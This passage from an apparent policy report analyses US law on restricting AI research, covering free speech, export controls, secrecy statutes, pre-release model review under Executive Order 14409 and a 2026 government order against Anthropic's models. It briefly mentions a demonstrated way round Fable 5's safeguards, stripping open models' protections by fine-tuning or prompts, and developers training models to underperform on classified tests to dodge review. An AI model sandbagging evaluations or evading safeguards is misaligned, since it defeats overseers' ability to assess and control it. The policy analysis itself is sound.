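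Anthropic needed time for outsiders to check the work, but it could still have announced on 16 November that it had a theoretical result with no practical effect, and given a publication date. Eurasia Review points to the handling of the asteroid 2024 YR4 as a better model. In February 2025 the European Space Agency published a 2.8% chance that it would hit the Earth, and a week later cut the figure to 0.001%. Cryptographers can't be quite as open as astronomers, because attackers could use what they publish. But a dated statement of which systems are affected, and how much computing an attack would take, would reveal far less than the method.

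The companies' own precautions are revealing some of this anyway. Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common elliptic curve used for keys and signatures. Google plans to drop P-256 signatures by 15 March 2027, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Governo dos EUA quer restringir pesquisas com IA sobre criptografia, diz agência*. Buterin's sources also pointed to elliptic curves. A foreign intelligence service can read these announcements and draw the same conclusion, while a small company with no cryptographer may not notice them.

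## Legal limits: free speech, export rules and secrecy law

Whether a restriction on research is lawful in the United States depends largely on what it restricts. American law gives researchers strong protection when they publish a result, but much less when they email the same result to a customer abroad. If a company refused to follow the NSA's draft rules on cryptography, the agency would have to defend the rules in court.

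### Orders against publishing

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Judges are most suspicious of prior restraint, an order that blocks speech in advance, because they have to guess what harm the speech would do. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court suggested that the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, but left room for few other exceptions. In 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices said the government had to show that publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country, and lawyers often treat these words as the test for prior restraint.

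That test might well allow the cipher paper to be published. A thief would still have to read it, write an attack and choose a victim, so the harm would be uncertain and indirect. The government would have a stronger case for blocking it if the paper came with working code that could immediately be used to empty bank accounts.

The closest precedent for publishing dangerous research is from 1979, when *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had found the information in public sources. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the article, arguing that public facts could become dangerous when combined.

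Warren (1979) granted the order in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* The judge accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid failed approaches and build one sooner. Only five countries had the weapon, 26 years after the first American test. He also reasoned that a later court could correct him if he wrongly stopped the article, but that wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. The Pentagon Papers, by contrast, were three to 20 years old, and no specific statute had covered them.

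In June Warren refused to lift the order. The government dropped the case after other newspapers published the secret, and the article appeared in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. No appeal court ruled on the order, so it doesn't bind other judges.

The opinion is also hard to reconcile with the 1971 wording it claimed to apply, which required that harm would "surely" result. Warren found only that the article "could possibly" help another country. A judge who followed his reasoning might block an AI paper because of a small chance of an enormous disaster, even though the 1971 wording, taken literally, would allow its publication.

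The government can more easily enforce a restriction that researchers have agreed to. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review. The NSA could enforce the reviews that come with security clearances much more easily than it could get a court order against a paper. Officials may also ask a company to withhold information, but in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) the Court held that they may not coerce private companies to suppress speech they dislike. The NSA's reported request for a pause was probably lawful if the companies were free to refuse.

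### When code counts as speech

A paper in English is obviously speech. Code is harder to classify because it can both explain a method to a reader and make a machine carry it out.

The main cases grew out of the encryption controls of the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper describing it, and the State Department refused permission for both. In 1999 a federal appeals court on the West Coast ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. But the court withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place. Rozenshtein (2024) points out in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that the opinion has been very influential despite having no legal force.

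In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a professor wanted to post encryption code on his website. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code, comparing it to a musical score, which few people can read but musicians use to communicate. The court said the government could still regulate what the code does if the rule passed intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a rule serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not restrict much more speech than necessary. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules passed. A year later a third court applied the same standard and upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

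The newest appeals ruling gives programmers less protection. New Jersey made it a crime to give unlicensed residents files that can program a 3D printer to make a gun. Defense Distributed, which publishes such files, sued. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, rejected the comparison with music, because a score can't make anything happen just by existing. Under this ruling, a court should ask what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it conveys. Purely functional code gets no protection. The company lost because it had not explained what its files expressed, and it had turned down a chance to add the details.

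Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) said the decision improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. But in the first sign since then, a federal judge in Delaware upheld a similar ban in September because the challengers had not shown that the code was expressive, according to CoastTV's *Federal judge strikes down Delaware ghost gun restrictions as unconstitutional*. Under this test, publishers must prove that people read their code. A university group whose code accompanies a paper could probably do that, but a company that distributes a finished program might not be able to.

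The Supreme Court may decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates something "without more", as Defense Distributed (2026) asked it to do in August. The court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. Edwards (2026), in *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*, takes this as a sign that at least one justice is interested.

### Are model weights speech?

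Rozenshtein argues that model weights usually aren't speech. People write source code partly for other people to read, but weights are billions of numbers that control what a machine does, and even an expert can't read them. People download them mainly to run the model. If weights were speech merely because they contain information about themselves, a padlock would be speech too, since the best way to learn how a lock works is to take one apart.

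The Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others argued in a 2024 comment to the US government that export controls on publishing weights might violate the First Amendment and hinder scientific dialogue. Some researchers study the weights directly to learn how a model works, and others need them to check a published result. The DVD decision also supports their argument, because the court presumed that the First Amendment covers even machine-readable code when one programmer sends it to another.

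Another argument is that a model expresses its developer's values. Özden (2026), in *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, discusses Anthropic's practice of training its models on a written constitution, alongside a Supreme Court case that treated custom wedding websites as "pure speech". This argument is more promising when a government orders a developer to change a model's values than when it limits who can download the model.

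Judges have so far been cautious about the related question of whether a model's output counts as speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined at an early stage to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

If other courts adopt Krause's approach, whether model weights count as speech will probably vary from one release to the next. A small model that a university publishes for others to examine looks expressive, while a large model that a company releases for customers to run looks functional. Rozenshtein also allows for exceptions, such as someone who posts weights as a protest against regulation. But a developer who convinces a court that its weights are speech can still lose, as the people who posted the DVD program did.

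### Why most research escapes export control

American export rules avoid most of these disputes by exempting published work. Unclassified technology or software generally counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on sharing it, for instance from a library, at an open conference or on a free website. Authors can also send a draft to editors and reviewers if they intend to make it public.

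A second exclusion covers fundamental research, which means work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely and have not agreed to restrict for commercial or security reasons. It protects results that researchers intend to publish but haven't yet, so a professor can discuss a half-finished project with a foreign colleague.

The policy behind this exclusion is NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan signed in 1985, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting research from American universities. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and the government should classify research where national security requires control. A president could revoke the directive, and it doesn't override statutes.

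Under these exclusions, a document that is controlled one day can be exempt the next. The American control list covers tools designed to defeat ciphers and the technology needed to develop them. If the group with the cipher paper has written detailed notes on how to build its code-breaking tool, the list could cover those notes.

| What the group does with the notes | Does it need an export licence? |
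|---|---|
| Keeps them as a trade secret and emails them to an engineer abroad | Possibly, depending on the country and any exemptions |
| Plans to publish them as fundamental research and emails them to the same engineer | No |
| Gives a sponsor a veto over publication on security grounds, then emails them | Possibly, as in the first case |
| Posts them on a public website | No |

Export rules can prohibit sharing a result privately with one foreigner but allow it to be published worldwide. This is a sensible way to control private transfers without censoring publications, but it rewards the wrong behaviour when a result is dangerous. A careless group can post everything without permission, but one that accepts a security review may lose its exclusion from the rules until the restriction ends.

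The Bureau of Industry and Security could narrow these exclusions. Since 2020 it has controlled certain gun files that are ready to load into a 3D printer, even when someone has posted them online. It could try the same with model weights or attack code, and a court would then have to decide whether they were speech.

### Two secrecy laws

The president's ordinary power to classify information would do little to restrict private AI research, because it applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. Two older statutes apply more broadly.

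The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946, created a category called Restricted Data, which includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. An idea that fits this definition is secret as soon as someone has it, even if no official has marked it secret and the person works at a university and has never had a clearance. Lawyers call such information "born secret". The government can prosecute people who disclose it with reason to believe that it will harm the United States or help another country, and can ask a court to stop them, as it did with *The Progressive*.

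An AI version of nuclear secrecy law might cover any method that cuts the computing needed for a given ability tenfold. Researchers would then have to recognise that they had made a secret discovery before they mentioned it to anyone. Physical barriers also made nuclear secrecy more effective, since a country that learns how to build a bomb still needs uranium or plutonium and large factories. A group that learns a better way to train AI may need only computers it already owns.

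The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 made permanent a version of the wartime programme that Gross studied. The patent office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. An inventor who complies can appeal to the commerce secretary and claim compensation. Disobeying an order can lead to prison and loss of the right to a patent. In the early 2020s roughly 6,000 orders were in force, most of them renewals.

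The Invention Secrecy Act is a poor fit for AI research because it applies only when someone seeks a patent, and researchers usually post a paper or keep a trade secret instead. Mathematical results can't be patented in the United States, so the Act would not cover many attacks on ciphers. Its compensation provision is the part most worth copying, because people are more likely to report a dangerous discovery if they won't lose money by doing so.

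### The case for a new statute

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) makes the most detailed case that American law could accommodate restrictions on AI research. It considers classifying dangerous research and requiring developers to get a licence before they train a model, release its weights or offer it through an API. Scher also worked on the draft treaty to halt the development of superintelligence.

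| Restriction | Likely treatment in court, according to Mark and Scher | Needs a new statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying AI research | Presumed unconstitutional unless the government shows direct, immediate and irreparable harm | Yes |
| Licensing AI models | Likely to survive with clear standards and procedural safeguards | Yes |

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the training algorithms that people write, but not the model weights. Classification would be the kind of prior restraint that the Supreme Court rejected in the Pentagon Papers case, and the government would need hard evidence of the danger to justify it. They concede that AI has produced nothing comparable to a nuclear explosion.

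A licensing system would be more likely to survive a court challenge, even if courts treated models as speech. The agency would have to publish clear standards, decide quickly, allow appeals to a court and bear the burden of justifying a refusal. Judges would probably uphold safety tests based only on a model's capabilities, regardless of the content of its output. But a test for bioweapon instructions depends on that content, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

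Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to show that the government could pass even this test. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching law and peaceful negotiation to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups planned an imminent attack. This precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the law covered help to particular groups and left people free to speak independently. Someone who posts weights publicly is not helping any particular group.

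Mark and Scher also rely too heavily on the Bernstein case. They say the appeals court declined to treat machine-readable code as speech, and they compare model weights to such code. According to Krause, the court gave no opinion on whether such code is speech because it had no evidence about how people used it. Their conclusion about weights may still be right, but Bernstein doesn't support it.

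Mark and Scher argue that Congress must act before agencies do. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied partly on the Defense Production Act, a law for securing military supplies. Mark and Scher consider that law a risky basis for keeping software from the public.

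In 2026 the Commerce Department complicated this argument by using export law to shut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5 with a single letter. Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, says that Congress deliberately wrote the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 broadly, and argues that courts will uphold agencies' export decisions. An agency therefore already has considerable power over models that developers keep private. But it can't use export law to license a release to Americans alone, and export rules mostly don't cover published weights. Mark and Scher are right that a general licensing system needs a new statute.

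They also want Congress to exempt the new regulator from ordinary procedure. An important rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in final review, a total of 240 days, not counting the time needed to write it. If the computing needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it would fall more than threefold in that time. Getting permission to collect information from companies could take even longer. Mark and Scher put it at up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

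Mark and Scher worry less about due process, the rule that government must act fairly before it takes away someone's liberty or property. Courts rarely strike down economic regulation on this ground, and developers have no fundamental right to build a model. They still advise lawmakers to say when in the process a developer becomes entitled to a licence. A company that has spent a billion dollars on training, relying on an early approval, would have a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has only applied.

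Faster procedures would help a regulator keep up with AI, but would also remove some of the protection that makes licensing easier to defend. If the public can't comment on a standard before it takes effect, catching a bad one depends more on the courts, which are slow.

### Rules about who may take part

Governments can also restrict who learns about a technology. The American rule on deemed exports treats showing technology to a foreigner in the United States as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. The rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States or to people with protected status, such as refugees. A laboratory may therefore need a licence for one doctoral student but not for another. Most university work falls outside the rule because published and fundamental research are excluded. Companies have more reason to worry,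 as Anthropic learned in June.

A Norwegian case shows what can happen when a university and the authorities disagree about an exclusion. In December 2019, police arrested a professor at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) over his four Iranian students. The case involved a scanning electron microscope, which is standard equipment for studying materials but can also help to examine alloys for uranium centrifuges. A district court sentenced the professor to eight months in prison for sharing knowledge without a licence. The appeal court acquitted him because the work was basic research and the knowledge was already public.

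The acquittal came too late to save his academic career, according to *How Dual Use Puts Research Under the Microscope* in Issues in Science and Technology. A former colleague testified that before the arrest he had never applied for a licence to train Iranian or Chinese researchers on the microscope, and nobody at NTNU had objected. Afterwards the university demanded licence applications and checked guests' backgrounds. A professor in Bergen said that the long wait tempts people to hire a less skilled candidate who can start sooner. One Norwegian research centre stopped hiring from Iran, China, Russia and some other countries.

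Issues in Science and Technology argues that officials should check whether knowledge is basic or already public before they open a case, instead of leaving the defendant to prove it in court. This would not weaken protection of secrets, since the exceptions already exist. It would spare researchers an investigation, which in this case did more damage than the sentence.

Sanctions can also affect conferences and journals. In May 2019, after the United States put Huawei on its Entity List, the IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing papers, though they could still submit their own and attend conferences. Chinese researchers protested, and the IEEE lifted the ban within days after American officials clarified the rules. US sanctions law has largely exempted published information since 1988, but an organiser unsure of the details may find it safest to turn people away.

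### Europe and China

Under the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". Governments may still limit this freedom by law if the limit is necessary and proportionate. European courts therefore weigh the competing interests, without as strong a presumption against prior restraint as American courts apply. Officials can also interpret the European export exemption for basic research narrowly, as Dutch officials did in the bird flu case.

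China's constitution also mentions freedom of scientific research, but Chinese courts can't strike down a law for violating it. In August 2020 the government added several AI technologies to its list of restricted exports, including speech synthesis and personalised recommendations. The change gave it a say in any sale of TikTok, whose recommendation system was its most valuable part. Chinese companies nevertheless give away some of the world's best open models. The government could legally restrict these releases much more, but it has apparently decided that openness serves its interests.

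### The easiest target to defend

In the United States, restrictions on intended applications face the fewest legal obstacles. The right to free speech does not protect someone who uses a broken cipher to rob a bank, and existing laws on hacking, fraud and weapons apply whether or not the offender used AI. The government can enforce these laws without deciding whether code or weights are speech. It faces more legal obstacles when it tries to prevent misuse by denying the technology to everyone who might have a bad purpose, because it is then restricting access rather than use.

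Restrictions on technical features are the next easiest to defend. Requiring a licence for models that test above a set level of ability would probably take an act of Congress. A court might still decide that some weights are speech, but a carefully written law would have a reasonable chance of being upheld. An order against publishing a paper is the hardest to defend, unless the author has agreed to the restriction or the government can prove a danger close to that of a hydrogen bomb.

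## What enforcement would require

A lawful restriction still needs people to define what it covers, find the work that fits the definition, decide each case in time to make a difference, stop the release, and punish anyone who goes ahead anyway.

| Task | Publications | Intended applications | Technical features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define | Hard, because the danger depends on what readers can already do | Easy for crimes such as bank robbery, hard for dual-use work | Easy for training compute, harder for abilities |
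| Find | Hard, because anyone can write a paper | Hard before the harm, unless a provider sees the requests | Easier, because few developers can train the strongest models |
| Decide in time | Weeks for a careful review | Seconds for a provider's filter, years for a court | Days or weeks of testing |
| Stop | One upload defeats the control | A provider can close an account, but only on its own service | Possible until someone posts the weights |
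| Punish | Authors are easy to identify, but the law protects speech | Courts already do this when they can reach the offender | Works on large companies, much less on foreign ones |

A vague definition makes every later task harder. If a rule covers "research that could endanger national security", the group with the cipher paper can't tell whether to submit it, and the official who reads it has to work out both what the rule means and what the paper does. A precise definition saves time but shows people how to avoid the rule, as happened with satellite images.

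Punishment comes too late to undo a release. It can deter the next person, but probably not one who posts anonymously.

### Finding the dangerous papers

Restrictions on publications are the hardest to apply across a whole field. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that researchers post 10,000 papers, ten of them dangerous. A screening program catches 90% of the dangerous papers and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

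- dangerous papers stopped = 10 × 0.9 = 9
- dangerous papers missed = 10 − 9 = 1
- harmless papers held = 9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500

The program classifies 95% of papers correctly, yet 98% of the ones it holds are harmless. Harmless papers outnumber dangerous ones 999 to 1, so even a low error rate produces far more false alarms than correct detections.

arXiv received 42,152 submissions in October 2026. If one in a thousand were dangerous, the program would have stopped 38 of the 42 dangerous papers, missed four and held about 2,100 harmless ones. arXiv would need more than 100 full-time experts to clear the held papers if each paper took an expert a day. Its moderators are volunteers. One in a thousand is probably too high for a server that covers astronomy and pure mathematics. If only one paper in 10,000 is dangerous, the program holds more than 500 harmless papers for each dangerous one it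 stops.

A second program with the same error rates could recheck the 509 held papers. If its mistakes were unrelated to the first program's, it would release all but about 25 of the harmless ones. It would also release one of the nine dangerous papers, so two would get through instead of one. In practice the second program would probably repeat many of the first one's mistakes, because both would have been trained on the same past examples. Both would also be least reliable on a new kind of danger, and neither could stop an author from posting the paper on a personal website.

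Screening models is much easier because there are fewer of them. Stanford HAI's list of notable models for 2025 has 95 entries, so an agency could test every one without screening first. This advantage shrinks if the agency also has to cover modified versions. Alibaba's Qwen models are the basis of roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

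Providers who screen requests for forbidden uses also get many false alarms, but each one does less harm. A programmer whose harmless request triggers one of Fable 5's classifiers gets an answer from a weaker model moments later, while a researcher whose paper triggers a review might wait weeks.

### How long a secret lasts

Stopping a release helps only until somebody else gets the same result. How long that takes increasingly depends on how far behind rival AI models are. Analysts usually measure this lag by finding the earliest closed model that did as well on a test as a given open-weight model, then counting the months between the two releases. The leading open-weight models are Chinese, so the same figures give a rough idea of China's position.

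Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier vary with the test. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* used a general index of ability. Epoch AI used its own index, and later measured cybersecurity skills separately in an October entry on its *Open-weight models* page. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its cybersecurity results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tested individual Chinese models.

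| Test | Date (2026) | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | June | 2 to 3.5 months | yaroslavvb |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| UK cybersecurity tests | July | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| CAISI tests | May and July | About 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 6 for GLM-5.2 | National Law Review |
| Epoch cybersecurity analysis | October | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

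In December, Ta Nea's *Η NSA «φρενάρει» την έρευνα για την κρυπτογράφηση με τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of the Reuters report on the NSA, mentioned estimates that put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones.

Short estimates of the lag tend to come from public tests, which developers can practise for. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten on the private ones. The estimate of six to seven months is probably the best guide for a code-breaking result, because it is recent and measures a related skill. All of these figures compare publicly available models, but OpenAI and Anthropic found the cryptographic weaknesses with unreleased ones, so their rivals may be further behind than the table suggests.

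When AI models do the research, a secret lasts for roughly the sum of two periods:

time the secret lasts = time until a rival has a good enough model + time that model needs to find the result

Rivals could once take years to rediscover a secret result, as they did with IBM's attack on ciphers, but Claude Mythos Preview took only 60 hours to find its attack on HAWK. If a rival's model is six and a half months behind, and someone thinks to ask it to look for the attack, such a secret lasts six and a half months and a few days.

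Models can also work backwards from small disclosures. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had analyzed Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, and turned them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Software makers have long relied on a short delay between publishing a fix and someone exploiting the flaw it reveals. That delay is shrinking, and a vague public warning about a cipher might reveal nearly as much as a published fix.

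Slow decisions can use up a lead of three to eight months. The 240 days that Mark and Scher counted for an ordinary American rule would take all of it. A 30-day review would take a third of a 90-day lead if work stopped in the meantime. Ta Nea reported that people in the industry had told Reuters that Anthropic's cryptography research had already been on hold for two months.

Uren (2026) interprets a joint warning in June from the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking abilities away from malicious users. A regime that accepts this would treat a delay as time for repairs, and would make the delay last as long as the repairs take.

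### After the weights are out

The weights of even a very large model fit on an ordinary hard drive, since a trillion parameters stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte. Once a developer has posted the weights, anyone can copy and run them without contacting the developer. Alibaba's Qwen models have been downloaded more than a billion times. Deleting the posted file removes only one copy, and a court can order only the people it can identify and reach to delete theirs.

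*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that people can get around an open model's built-in protections by training it further or by finding prompts that defeat them. Fable 5's classifiers run on Anthropic's computers, where users can't switch them off, but someone who downloads a model doesn't have to run a classifier at all. Leicht observes in *Locked Down* that the US government accepted Fable 5 because of this kind of safeguard, which will never work for open models.

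*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work only "at the right chokepoints". A rule therefore has to apply to something a government can still control, such as unpublished weights, the chips used to train a model, or the companies that host it.

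The United States already has an export rule on model weights, issued in January 2025. It covers weights trained in other countries if the developer used a data centre built around American AI chips, but it exempts published weights, so it doesn't apply to a foreign laboratory that releases its model's weights publicly. The Commerce Department had said it would rescind the rule, but National Law Review found in July 2026 that it was still legally in force, though not being enforced. Officials could start enforcing it again without notice. The department planned to replace it by the end of September.

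Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. Since January 2026, the Commerce Department has considered exports of one class of Nvidia chips to China case by case, subject to nine certifications. Among other things, cloud companies that receive the chips must promise not to transfer the weights of models trained on them. This restricts future models but not those already on the internet.

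Hosting companies are the last of these chokepoints, since many customers would rather rent a large model than run it themselves. Lawfare describes proposals to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and says Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called sanctions an option. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad limits on open models. A hosting rule would probably keep American banks from using Chinese models, but it wouldn't affect a criminal running one on a few rented computers.

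Assessing the risk before a developer publishes the weights would make more sense. Tech Policy Press argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks, like any other AI company. Licensing each download would be worse, because the developer would have to check every recipient. Just Security warns that such licensing would destroy open access and still do little about domestic misuse.

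### Executive Order 14409

The United States has tried reviewing models before release through an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a voluntary process:

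1. Agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack and defend computer systems. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sending the model to other trusted partners.
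4. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

This is a capability threshold based only on skill with computer systems, so it would not cover a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking. A separate section controls applications, by directing the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

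The order also states that nothing in its section on models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Officials therefore can't use this section as their authority for a licence, but it doesn't ban licensing. Another clause preserves whatever powers the agencies have under other laws, including export control.

The process built on existing testing by CAISI. By May, five companies (Google, Microsoft, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments. No statute makes CAISI permanent, and the June order gave the decisive role to the NSA instead. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were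 taking part, according to DiMolfetta's (2026) *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

Officials finished the detailed framework by the 1 August deadline. According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

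*Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) identifies gaps in a voluntary scheme. A major developer might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details about many companies' models in government computers would also give spies an attractive target.

### The June order and how it ended

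Ten days after the president signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without Anthropic's consent. Its letter reached the company at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to Mondaq's *License To Model*, and switched both models off worldwide.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both sides had shown how to get past Fable 5's safeguards, that the result could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that applying the same standard across the industry would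 essentially halt new releases.

According to Harvard Law Review, the letter cited the rule on military-intelligence users and a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Both give the department power over exports, so the order was lawful only if Anthropic was exporting something.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers what might have counted as the export. The model's weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself, but they never left Anthropic's servers. A control on them would mainly have affected foreign employees, including some of the people needed to repair the safeguards. The government could also argue that any of the model's answers that help someone build a hacking tool are controlled information. That might justify blocking those answers, but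 to block every foreign user, the government would have to show that the company's filters didn't work.

The remaining possibility is that using the model counts as an export. Under the deemed-export rule, the department would have to show that Anthropic "released" technology to its users, who receive answers but never see the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review notes that the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has said that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government's best reply is that someone could distill the model by training a copy on a huge number of its answers. But people can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, with a lot of effort, and the rule still excludes finished programs. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests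 that many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, before any court had settled the question. It had first let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work beside government testers, and significant computing power for their research. None of the department's letters appeared in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules.

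### Voluntary review or licensing?

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the framework a "de facto" licensing system. Executive Order 14409 does not formally require anyone to get permission, but a developer who skips the review now knows the Commerce Department can shut off a model within hours. Bove cites a report that officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. When refusing a request leads to an order like this one, the next company will find it hard to treat a request as optional.

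De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes a similar argument about the two weeks when OpenAI could offer GPT-5.6 only to approved customers. De Mooy found no legal basis for the process, only government pressure and the companies' likely judgment that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

In December, VandeHei reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the arrangement was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". He did not name the models or explain what would have happened if the companies had released them anyway. If the report is right, the NSA is already doing the main job of a licensing agency. VandeHei described the government's work with the companies as smart and proactive.

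Some companies may hold a model back without being threatened, for example after learning from the NSA that it can break into power stations. Companies have asked for tests of this kind, and the agency has expertise that they lack. Outsiders can't judge how voluntary the process is, because the participants and outcomes are secret and they can't see what happens to a company that says no.

### Who decides, and who checks

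Security is a good reason to keep the tests themselves classified. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to do badly on them and so avoid review. Foreign agencies could also learn from the tasks which attacks the NSA considers realistic, and from a list of results which American model was most worth stealing. Some of the tests may rely on flaws that nobody has repaired.

The rules themselves can be public. In the 1990s every software company knew that it could export encryption with 40-bit keys, while the NSA kept its code-breaking methods secret. De Mooy proposes the same division for AI. The government would publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review but keep the tests classified, so that a developer could predict before the end of training whether its model would need a review. The public would get yearly figures on how many models officials had reviewed, how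 long the reviews took and what officials decided. Publishing a threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it, but at present they can't tell where the threshold is.

Reviews also need a firm time limit. The order allows up to 30 days but does not define when the period starts or what happens when it ends. De Mooy would let the developer release the model when time runs out, unless the government invokes a specific law and gives its reasons. This would press the agency to work quickly. It could also let a dangerous model through if the testers were short of staff, so officials would need a lawful way to stop a release in an emergency.

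A developer who thinks the NSA has made a mistake has few options. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons, with secrets removed, and a right of appeal to a different authority. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing weights should include free-speech protections even though courts haven't decided whether weights are speech. That would be prudent, because one successful lawsuit could end a system without them.

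Unchecked discretion also makes it easier to punish a company for political reasons. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the process for choosing trusted partners could be used against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was in such a conflict when the June letter arrived. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and that the defence secretary publicly celebrated the order. Amazon's report gave officials a genuine reason to act, so this doesn't prove that the motive was political. But without published standards, Anthropic could not show that the government was treating it differently from its competitors.

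The power to choose who gets early access is valuable too. About 100 organisations had early access in August, and the government had not publicly explained how it picked them. A hospital or small security firm left off the list gets the best defensive tools later than its competitors and can't find out why. Foreign governments also worry about American control over access. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that the United States could turn off the models other economies depend on.

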